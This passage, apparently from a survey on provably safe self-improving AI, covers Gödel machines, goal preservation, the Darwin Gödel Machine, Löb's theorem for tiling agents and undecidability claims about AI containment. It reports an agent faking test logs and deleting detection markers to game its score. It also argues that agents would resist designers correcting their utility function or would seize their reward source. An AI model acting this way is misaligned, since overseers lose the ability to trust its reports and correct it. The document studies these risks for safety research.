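A false axiom can do even more damage when observations contradict it. Suppose the machine reads 80 litres at one step and 88 at the next, and records both readings as theorems that contradict the axiom. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the searcher could then prove the target theorem for any candidate. Schmidhuber's remedy is to use probabilities, since a prediction that is only 99% certain does not contradict a surprising observation. He thinks a probabilistic version may be the most realistic one anyway, because physical hardware makes errors. But the guarantee is no longer certain in that version, because none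 of the theorems are.

The initial software also has to match its description. If a bug makes the checking routine accept the wrong kind of theorem, the machine will run a rewrite it has not proved useful. If the code differs from the axioms that describe it, every proof about "continuing to search" is about a different program. The initial problem solver also acts before the machine has proved anything, so it would control the tank's inlet during the search for the first rewrite. The optimality theorem does not cover this period, and engineers would have to verify the first controller separately.

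Even with true axioms and correct code, the machine is only as safe as its utility function. Suppose the controller gets one unit of utility for every litre it lets in, with no penalty for overflow. A program that never shuts the inlet has the highest utility, and this is easy to prove. The machine would replace a safe controller with this program, and the change would be optimal in the theorem's sense.

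A penalty for overflow helps, but enough extra water can outweigh it. If an overflow subtracts 1,000 units of utility, a rewrite that causes one overflow and lets in 2,000 more litres still counts as an improvement. To make the rule strict, engineers could require the target theorem to also state that neither the new program nor anything it later turns into will let the tank overflow. Schmidhuber's own target theorem concerns only utility. One of his examples is a machine with a 100-year life that proves it should spend 10 years building itself faster hardware from the physical resources around it. People's need for those resources would affect the decision only if the utility function took that need into account.

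Finally, the machine has to find proofs in time. The searcher gives each proof technique $w$ a share of time proportional to its initial probability $P(w)$. If a technique would write the proof in $f$ steps, the search needs at most a fixed multiple of $f/P(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of growth as problems get harder, but the factor $1/P(w)$ can be enormous. With ten instructions to choose from, a technique that is 20 instructions long has a probability of $10^{-20}$. If it would write a proof in 1,000 steps, the search could take about $10^{23}$ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second.

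Schmidhuber hopes that early rewrites will speed up the searcher. Some of these should be easy to justify, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead. Other improvements have no proof, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sound gate must miss some of them. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, because people couldn't prove those improvements either. But people often adopt a change because it worked in trials, and a Gödel machine can do so only if its axioms let it prove from the trial results that the change is worth making.

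Finding too few proofs is a fairly safe failure, because the machine stays as it is. False axioms and badly chosen utility functions are more dangerous because they allow harmful rewrites.

### Would the machine keep its goals?

A machine that can rewrite all of itself might rewrite its utility function to make huge rewards easy to get. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can change this function only after proving that the change is useful according to the current one.

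Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied when this kind of protection works. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues found that it depends on how the system evaluates its future. In their model, each action has an effect in the world and also selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. They compared three kinds of agent:

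| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it assumes will choose later actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either the present or the modified one | Adopts a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | May modify itself in any way, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | The present one | The modified one | Makes only harmless modifications |

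In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. A hedonistic agent makes this change because its future self will then rate every position as perfect. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the total comes to 100, the highest value possible, whatever happens on the board. An ignorant agent might make the same change by accident. A realistic agent foresees that its future self would stop trying to win, which is a worse outcome according to its current utility function.

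In symbols, a realistic agent at time $t$ values an action $a_k$ after the history $h_k$ as

$$Q_t(h_k, a_k) = E\big[u_t(h_{k+1}) + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}(h_{k+1})\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}$ is the value of everything that follows. The utility function $u_t$ is the present one, while $\pi_{k+1}$ is the policy that the action has just selected.

The theorem about realistic agents mainly assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, and that its beliefs and utility function depend only on what happens in the world, not on the record of its modifications. Under these assumptions, at every later step that the agent actually reaches, its current policy does as well by the original utility function as the first policy would have done. The proof is another induction over time. An optimal policy never selects a successor that would act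 worse after some possible observation, because the agent gives every observation some probability and the choice would therefore lower expected utility. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies.

A Gödel machine is close to the realistic agent because it scores the future by its present utility function, and its proof must account for what the rewritten machine will do. The theorem about the realistic agent does not carry over directly, because a Gödel machine may start with a poor problem solver instead of an optimal policy. The target theorem protects its goals instead.

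Preserving a goal is desirable only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers got the utility function wrong and want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. Their theorem doesn't establish this, since their model includes only changes the agent makes to itself, but the reasoning is the same. Suppose the tank's owner wants to raise the penalty for an overflow from 1,000 units to 100,000. A controller with the higher penalty would let in less water, so preventing the change scores higher under the old function. For similar reasons, an agent meant to learn its values over time would prefer to stop learning.

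The result also does not protect the agent's inputs. The chess agent could keep its utility function and tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins. In Schmidhuber's usual set-up, the reward arrives as an input, so a Gödel machine could keep its goal unchanged and still take control of whatever sends the reward.

### Replacing the proof with a test

Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink later worked on partial implementations, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no implementation was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. The systems that followed dropped the proof requirement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, illustrate why with a new testing tool, which sounds useful but may confuse a coding agent, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Better proof search alone would not settle whether the tool helps,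 because nobody has axioms about a language model from which the answer follows. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed estimating and minimising the probability of failure where proof is too difficult.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, a frozen language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the resulting child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.

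A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no better than its parent. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule deliberately. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents, and a rule requiring improvement would have excluded those two and their descendants. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that the change would lead to a net gain later.

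After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse. The improvements were sensible engineering, such as editing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. These results are good evidence that the changes improved coding ability, but they provide no evidence about properties the benchmarks don't measure.

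Zhang and colleagues also report that when the model's input became very long, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it produced a log of six passing tests that had never run. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the model later relied on such a log as evidence that its code worked. Zhang and colleagues treat this as hallucination, while Sakana AI counts it as reward hacking.

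The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem. They had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever it actually used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as removing invented results from the output. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, which left the detector with nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found gaming more common when they did not. They caught this case because the archive records every change.

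A proof requirement would not have prevented the agent from deleting the markers. The deletion improved the score that the researchers had defined, so a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function would have been right to make the change if it found a proof. The fault lay in the score, and in letting agents edit the code that their evaluation relied on. Moving the logging outside the agent would block this way of raising the score. But a limited test can still mislead over many rounds. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls.

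### The successors

Later systems search more efficiently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), co-authored by Schmidhuber, chooses parents by how well all their descendants have done. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as a way to approximate the Gödel machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the measure's true value could simulate a Gödel machine. The actual system has to estimate that value from existing descendants' test results, so the theorem does not certify any change it makes.

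In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures across several tasks, or its attempt at a task with another agent's, before it edits its code. With a small open model, their system's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, though much of its lead over the original Darwin system comes from its better starting point. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make an edit more likely to fix a real fault, but only for a simplified model in which an agent is a string of correct and incorrect parts.

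*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also led by Jenny Zhang, makes the biggest change to the design. In the Darwin system, a fixed procedure written by people determines what kind of change each parent makes. Hyperagents can rewrite that procedure as well. They improved from 0.0 to 0.71 at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, though the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Some had added a memory of past attempts and a tracker for their scores, and these improvements carried over to a new field. Given 50 rounds to produce agents that grade mathematics solutions, hyperagents from earlier runs typically produced a best agent that scored 0.63, while the initial hyperagent's best typically scored zero.

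The hyperagents still could not change how the system tested them, and in the main experiments they could not change how it selected parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for stability and safety. They also kept the final test tasks secret, but acknowledge that agents could still game the training tasks. They consider it promising to let hyperagents modify the evaluation. A Gödel machine may also rewrite its own gate, but it must first prove that the new one is better by the old standard, which a hyperagent would not have to do.

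## Whether a system can prove that its successor reasons correctly

If a Gödel machine's successor will also act on proofs, the old version has to show that those proofs are reliable. It can't do this by giving the successor the same axioms, even though it already relies on them itself. Theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Martin Löb published in 1955 show that a consistent system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so it can't prove this about a successor with the same axioms either.

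### What a theory cannot prove about itself

A theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Both results apply to a theory $T$ under these assumptions:

- A program can list the axioms of $T$.
- $T$ includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
- "$T$ proves $P$", written $\Box P$, is an arithmetical formula that follows the definition of a proof step by step.

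Such a formula exists because a proof is a finite string of symbols, which one can encode as a number. $T$ can therefore prove facts about its own proofs.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if $T$ is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. With $\bot$ for a contradiction such as $0=1$, and $\vdash$ for "proves":

$$\text{if } T \nvdash \bot, \text{ then } T \nvdash \neg\Box\bot$$

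Löb's theorem is about the statement "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true". $T$ can prove this only when it can prove $P$ outright:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which $P$ is a contradiction, $\bot$. "If $T$ proves $\bot$, then $\bot$ is true" means that $T$ is consistent, so if $T$ proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem, $T$ would also prove $\bot$.

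*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists four ingredients in the proof of Löb's theorem. Three are properties of provability: if $T$ proves $P$, then $T$ proves $\Box P$; $\Box(P \rightarrow Q)$ and $\Box P$ together imply $\Box Q$; and $\Box P$ implies $\Box\Box P$. The fourth is a self-referential sentence $L$, "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $P$", so that $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow P)$. Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.

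1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves what $L$ says, so $\Box L \rightarrow \Box(\Box L \rightarrow P)$. Splitting the last part gives $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box P)$.
2. Since $\Box L$ implies $\Box\Box L$, this shortens to $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$.
3. By the supposition, $\Box P$ implies $P$, so $\Box L \rightarrow P$.
4. This is exactly what $L$ says, so $T$ has proved $L$.
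5. $T$ can therefore prove $\Box L$, and step 3 then gives $P$.

### How the obstacle arises

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied this to self-modification. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked with the Berkeley research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

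Take the tank that must stay at or below 100 litres. Controller $C_0$ acts only when it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to $C_1$, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same $T$. From $C_1$'s code, $C_0$ can prove that

$$C_1 \text{ takes action } a \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$$

To approve its successor $C_1$, a system $C_0$ needs to prove that every action $C_1$ takes is safe. The missing step is $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a)$, meaning that if an action is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, $C_0$ can prove this for a given action only if it can prove that the action is safe, so knowing how carefully $C_1$ reasons doesn't help.

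The difficulty is clearest for an action that is plainly unsafe, such as leaving the inlet fully open at 98 litres. $C_0$ only has to show that $C_1$ will never find a proof in $T$ that this is safe. But $T$ already proves that it is unsafe, so a proof of the opposite would make $T$ inconsistent. Ruling out such a proof therefore amounts to proving $T$ consistent, which $C_0$ cannot do, by Gödel's theorem. The problem arises when the successor decides what to do by finding proofs of its own. If it instead followed a fixed rule, such as "shut the inlet above 95", $C_0$ could verify that rule directly.

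$C_0$ could avoid the problem by checking each of $C_1$'s actions in advance, but then it would have no use for $C_1$. Reasoning about a mind whose outputs one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its exact moves but had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Formally, this kind of reasoning means proving statements of the form "every action that $C_1$ takes is safe" without naming the actions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report on the subject, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents as one part of keeping an "intelligence explosion" aligned with human interests.

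The obstacle can appear even when the successor is no smarter than the system that builds it. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs before it may act. The machine can't conclude from this report that the statement is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows that the check will succeed.

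Löb's theorem can also make a system that acts on proofs choose badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing; otherwise it takes the $10. If such a proof exists, the agent takes the $5. This makes the statement true, because in logic "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, it finds the proof and takes the $5. A gate that compares "accept" with "reject" by proving what follows from each would need protection against the same error.

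### Weaker theories and endless sequences

A theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let $T_0$ be PA, and let each $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus the axioms "if $T_k$ proves $P$, then $P$" for every $P$. A controller that reasons in $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in $T_9$, which can approve one that uses $T_8$, and so on. The tenth successor uses $T_0$ and cannot approve even a copy of itself.

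Each successor can prove less than the one before. The statements it can no longer prove are mostly about the theories themselves, so it may still control the tank just as well, but it needs those statements to approve successors. Starting with a stronger theory allows more handovers, but they still run out. For example, a controller that uses a single theory combining all the $T_k$ may pick any $T_k$ for its successor, but once it has picked $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$, at most a million further handovers remain.

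Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore also considered infinite sequences, in which each theory proves the next one reliable and no theory is the last. These lead to the procrastination paradox. Suppose that the tank needs cleaning at some point, and that version $n$ cleans it unless it finds a proof in $T_n$ that a later version will. (The numbering now runs forward, so $T_{n+1}$ belongs to the successor.) Version $n$ can reason that if its successor finds a proof that a still later version will clean the tank, then one will, because $T_n$ proves $T_{n+1}$ reliable. If the successor finds no such proof, it will clean the tank itself. Either way a later version cleans the tank, so version $n$ leaves it dirty. Every version reasons like this, so the tank stays dirty forever and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

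Such theories can still be consistent. One construction defines $T_n$ as PA plus the rule that whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true, unless one of the first $n$ candidate proofs derives a contradiction from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Checking $n$ candidates is a finite task, so if ZFC is consistent, each $T_n$ can prove that the exception doesn't apply and that $T_{n+1}$ is reliable. The theories avoid contradiction because none of them rules out a later candidate that derives a contradiction from ZFC and so ends the chain. In fact, each one proves that such a candidate exists, and so that ZFC is inconsistent, which very few mathematicians believe.

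An endless sequence can still preserve safety limits, but only if people don't trust everything the system proves. "The level never exceeds 100" is a $\Pi_1$ statement about the mathematical model of the tank, and a consistent theory that includes PA never proves a false $\Pi_1$ statement. If the level did exceed 100 at some step, a finite calculation would show this, and the theory could carry out that calculation and contradict its own proof. But a consistent theory could prove "Somebody will eventually clean the tank" even if it were false, because no finite calculation refutes it. Engineers could fix this by setting a deadline, such as 1,000 steps.

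### Changing what permits an action

Another approach is to let a machine that may act once it has proved $P$ also act once it has proved $\Box P$. This solves the problem with the assistant, but Weaver shows that it isn't enough. The machine might prove "either $P$ is true or $P$ is provable" without being able to prove either half. That ought to permit the action, since each half would, but the rule requires a proof of one half or the other.

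The gap also appears for claims about every time step. A machine might prove that for every $n$ it can prove the tank safe at step $n$, and still be unable to prove that the tank is safe at every step. Weaver shows that no consistent theory $T$ of the usual kind can always get from the first claim to the second. $T$ can prove that, for every number $g$, it proves "$g$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction". If $g$ doesn't encode one, a simple check confirms it, and if $g$ does, $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything. If $T$ could conclude that *no* number encodes a proof of a contradiction, it would prove its own consistency.

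Weaver closes both gaps by adding a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. Any true statement that the system derives is assertible, and if every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the claim. With a further axiom that its main axioms are assertible, the system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. A machine that may act on assertible statements can then rely on its assistant. It can also act on "either $P$ is true or $P$ is provable", because $P$ is assertible in either case.

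In exchange, the system must give up the general inference from "$P$ is assertible" to "$P$", and the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility. With either principle, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would create a paradox. So $C_0$ can prove that the safety of $C_1$'s actions is assertible, but not that the actions are safe. People can conclude that the actions are safe themselves, at least for statements of arithmetic. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. The proof assumes that the axioms are true, which the system could not establish about itself.

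Ahrenbach instead reconsiders the logic of knowledge and belief. In the standard logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. If the agent can also think about sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem implies that it knows everything, including falsehoods. The standard logic of belief fails in a similar way. Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this. A logic that keeps the ordinary rules of reasoning and allows self-reference should give up the step from "I know $P$" to "I know that I know $P$".

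Dropping the assumption that anyone who knows $P$ also knows that they know it may suit a model of human knowledge, because people often know things without realising it. It helps less when "know" means "have a proof in $T$". PA already proves that if $T$ proves $P$, then $T$ proves that it proves $P$, so a designer can't simply drop the assumption.

### Probabilities instead of certainty

Löb's theorem does not carry over from proof to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong. A system could be very confident in its successor's conclusions without having proved that they are always true.

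To judge whether its successor probably reasons correctly when it can't prove so, a system needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, supplies them by treating each probability as a price in a betting market. It requires that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A system that meets this requirement eventually becomes almost certain that its axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to some enormous length, even though it can't prove them consistent. However, these guarantees apply only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that the early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for approving the first successor.

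Demski and colleagues also prove new tiling theorems. In their terms, one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation they would face.

The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is a plan without it that produces the same outward behaviour. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the first plan can't be better than the second, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

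An agent that makes one choice at a time does have to trust its later self, and this can go wrong. Suppose that it must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red as well, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green. The theorem for such agents therefore assumes that problems of this kind do not occur. It also has two assumptions that matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement:

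- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and cannot force further modifications.
- The agent's estimate of how well its best choice will turn out is at least as high as the true maximum, even before it knows what that choice is.

The first excludes nearly everything people mean by recursive self-improvement, such as rewriting a whole program or building a successor from scratch, but Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax it considerably. They compare the second to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

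*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about estimates. If the agent misjudges the value of its best choice by at most $\varepsilon$, it prefers a self-modification by at most $\varepsilon$, so the proof does not amplify the error. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the paper shows that the average error shrinks to zero. This still requires either assumptions about how choices in different situations affect one another, or an agent that must explore its environment.

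An agent's average error can go to zero even if it never stops making serious mistakes. For example, an agent that badly misjudges a modification in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only seven such mistakes in the first million rounds, but any one of them could involve the modification that removes the gate. Exploration carries a similar risk, because an agent that must try every option will eventually try leaving the inlet open.

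Even without errors, the theorems show only that the agent has no *strict* preference for changing itself, so it may still make a change it considers equally good. The theorems also do not show that the original agent was safe. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this work is far from offering significant practical advice.

### Provers that replace their own proof checkers

Working software has avoided the obstacle by proving something more modest. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. Milawa starts with a simple checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs written in the most basic steps. Ten more levels follow, each accepting new kinds of steps. Level 2 can apply many derived rules in one step, and Level 11 can carry out whole proof strategies.

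Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the user must prove what Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call the fidelity claim. Leaving out some technical details, it is

$$\forall x\,\big[\text{New}(x) \rightarrow \exists p\,\big(\text{Level1}(p) \wedge \text{conclusion}(p) = \text{conclusion}(x)\big)\big]$$

The current checker must accept a proof that whenever the new checker accepts $x$ as a proof of some formula, there is a Level 1 proof $p$ of the same formula.

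The claim establishes only that Level 1 could prove anything the new checker proves, not that what Level 1 proves is true. In symbols, it has the form $\Box_{\text{new}} P \rightarrow \Box_1 P$ instead of $\Box_{\text{new}} P \rightarrow P$, so Löb's theorem does not rule out proving it. Every level's claim refers back to Level 1, not to the level before, so small departures can't accumulate over ten switches.

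The new levels make proofs shorter. Even for a simple lemma about lists, Milawa's proof took up 4.7 million memory cells. Davis found that proofs about the advanced strategies would have been overwhelmingly large if written entirely in Level 1 steps. He used the Level 11 prover to find all the fidelity proofs before anyone had reason to trust it, then translated each into a form that the preceding level could check. If an error in Level 11 had produced a bad proof, the lower levels would have rejected it.

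People still need a reason to trust Level 1. Davis found it unconvincing to use a prover to verify itself, which he compared to asking somebody "Do you ever lie?" He kept Level 1 simple enough for people to inspect. Davis and Myreen later used a separate prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 1,700-line core follows that logic. They also verified the software that runs this core, down to the machine code. Their final theorem implies that Milawa will never accept a proof that true equals false, however anyone uses the switch command. The theorem still depends on HOL4, a model of the processor and 200 lines of unverified start-up code. Gödel's theorem permits this result because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's.

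CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes another verified prover, Candle, which implements HOL Light. HOL Light's logic is essentially the same as HOL4's, so a proof in HOL4 that Candle is sound has to assume something extra about sets that the logic itself can't prove. Candle's proof covers a fixed program, so it is a good model for a gate that never changes, while Milawa shows how a gate can change safely.

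Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes extending the idea to programs in general, so that a program could inspect and alter itself while running as long as each alteration came with a proof. Amin suggests that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting, and that it could lead to new ways of organising self-improving systems.

The tank's controllers could use Milawa's method. $C_0$ would prove that $C_1$ takes only actions that $T$ proves safe, and that $C_1$ will require the same of its own successor. $C_0$ would not have to prove that the actions themselves are safe. All later versions would then also take only actions that $T$ proves safe. People who believe the axioms of $T$ can conclude that every action is safe, and no controller has to prove that $T$ is reliable.

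No version can use a fidelity proof to justify a stronger theory. A stronger pump, for instance, requires a new axiom about the inflow, and a fidelity proof can't support this axiom because the old theory does not contain it. Somebody has to decide whether to add it based on evidence about the pump, and a mistake would affect every later version.

### How much the obstacle matters

A common objection is that none of this applies to trained neural networks. A language model doesn't derive its actions from a fixed list of axioms, and the people and models that approve its successor rely on tests and judgement, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from approving it. Mathematicians also trust PA without a proof from PA that it is consistent, and this doesn't seem to hinder their work.

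Supporters of this research usually reply that they doubt such judgement, or anything else short of proof, could make errors rare enough. If a system changes itself a billion times and one change in a million goes wrong, it makes a thousand bad changes. Supporters also want to understand when one mind is justified in trusting another that it can't predict, whether or not either uses formal logic. Both aims are reasonable, but neither shows that Löb's theorem is what limits today's systems. Nobody can yet state "the successor is safe" for a language model in a form that could be proved, and removing the obstacle the theorem creates would not change that.

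Hibbard objects that the universe is finite, so definitions of AI can avoid the problems of infinite sets. But no system could check every state of a successor like itself, so it would still have to rely on general reasoning. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

The strongest practical objection is that a fixed outside checker makes self-trust unnecessary. If every action needs a proof in $T$ that the checker accepts, no version of the system has to rely on another's reasoning. People trust the checker because they have inspected it or verified it in a stronger theory, as Davis and Myreen did. This completely removes the obstacle for commands to the tank's valve.

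Defenders of the tiling research reply that they began by requiring a proof for each change, and that the difficulty arises when the action is to build a successor. If every action of the successor must also pass the checker, the proof is easy, since it only has to show that the successor can't bypass the checker. But a successor may act where its actions can't be checked, such as on someone else's computers, or may have to act faster than anyone can check proofs. To approve such a successor, the current version would have to show in advance that the successor's reasoning leads only to safe actions. If the successor reasons in $T$, this again requires proving that whatever $T$ proves is true.

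## What undecidability theorems rule out

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about a successor that reasons as it does. Undecidability theorems apply more widely, to any automatic gate, whoever builds it and whatever axioms it uses. Alan Turing published the best known of them in 1936. These theorems do not imply that nobody can verify that an AI is safe, although writers on AI often draw that conclusion.

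### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A problem is decidable if a single program can answer every instance of it correctly, with yes or no, in a finite time. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops when run on a given input. To see that it is undecidable, suppose that a program $H(p, x)$ could always determine whether program $p$ stops on input $x$. One could then write a program $D$ that takes a program $p$, runs $H(p, p)$, and loops forever if the result is "stops" but stops if the result is "runs forever". When $D$ runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what $H$ outputs. $H$ is therefore wrong in this case, so no program can decide the halting problem.

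In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

In the tank example, suppose the safety property is "never leaves the inlet open above 95 litres". Given any program $M$ and input $w$, one can write a controller that keeps the inlet shut while it runs $M$ on $w$, and opens the inlet at 98 litres if $M$ ever stops. This controller is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether any given controller is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The general proof also builds a program that first runs $M$ on $w$. If $M$ stops, the program then imitates another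 one, chosen so that whether the property holds reveals whether $M$ stopped.

Rice's theorem assumes that programs can run for any length of time with unlimited memory, and that the algorithm checking them must always answer and never be wrong. It does not cover questions about the text of the code, such as whether it contains a loop.

### From Rice's theorem to "AI safety cannot be verified"

The common argument has four steps:

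1. An AI is a program.
2. Safety is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has this property.
4. Therefore nobody can verify that an AI is safe.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

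Step 1 needs a small qualification, because real computers have finite memory and someone could in principle check every state. This helps little in practice. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that checking one computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would need an even larger one to check it. Step 2 assumes that somebody can define safety exactly. If nobody can, verification fails for a reason unrelated to Rice's theorem.

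Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Although no single method works for every program, some method may still work for the program at hand, as the proof about the tank's controller shows. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no algorithm can settle every question in arithmetic.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) imagine a control program that blocks any AI action that would harm people and allows all others. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then, if the computation finishes, carries out a harmful routine. Predicting whether this program causes harm would therefore solve the halting problem. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program, that the state of the world can supply any program as its input, and that its language includes an operation that harms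 people.

This argument improves on the common one because it concerns a single fixed system given different inputs. If an assistant will run any code a user supplies and do something harmful when the code finishes, no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will do harm. This result depends on the assistant doing harm on some inputs. If a system does no harm on any input, the right prediction is always "no harm", and a proof might establish that. The seL4 kernel also runs arbitrary programs, and its proof holds whatever those programs do.

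The definition of containment is also strict, because it requires the control program to allow every harmless action. A program that blocked everything it could not prove harmless would protect people but would not meet the definition. Even *On Controllability of AI*, which argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, notes that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting the class of programs cannot help, because a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Neither feature prevents a proof. The seL4 proof covers code written in C, a general-purpose language, and the tank's proof covers every permitted water level. Alfonseca and colleagues also grant that people confidently run billions of unverified programs. They doubt that this practical safety would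 extend to a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

### A candidate that consults the gate

Moser and colleagues apply this reasoning to self-improvement. They give each program $p$ a score $J(p)$, which is 1 if $p$ halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

A candidate $q$ improves on the current program $p$ if $J(q) > J(p)$. The gate $V(p,q)$ is a program that always halts and outputs 1 to accept $q$ or 0 to reject it. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. No such gate is both sound and complete (Theorem 1).

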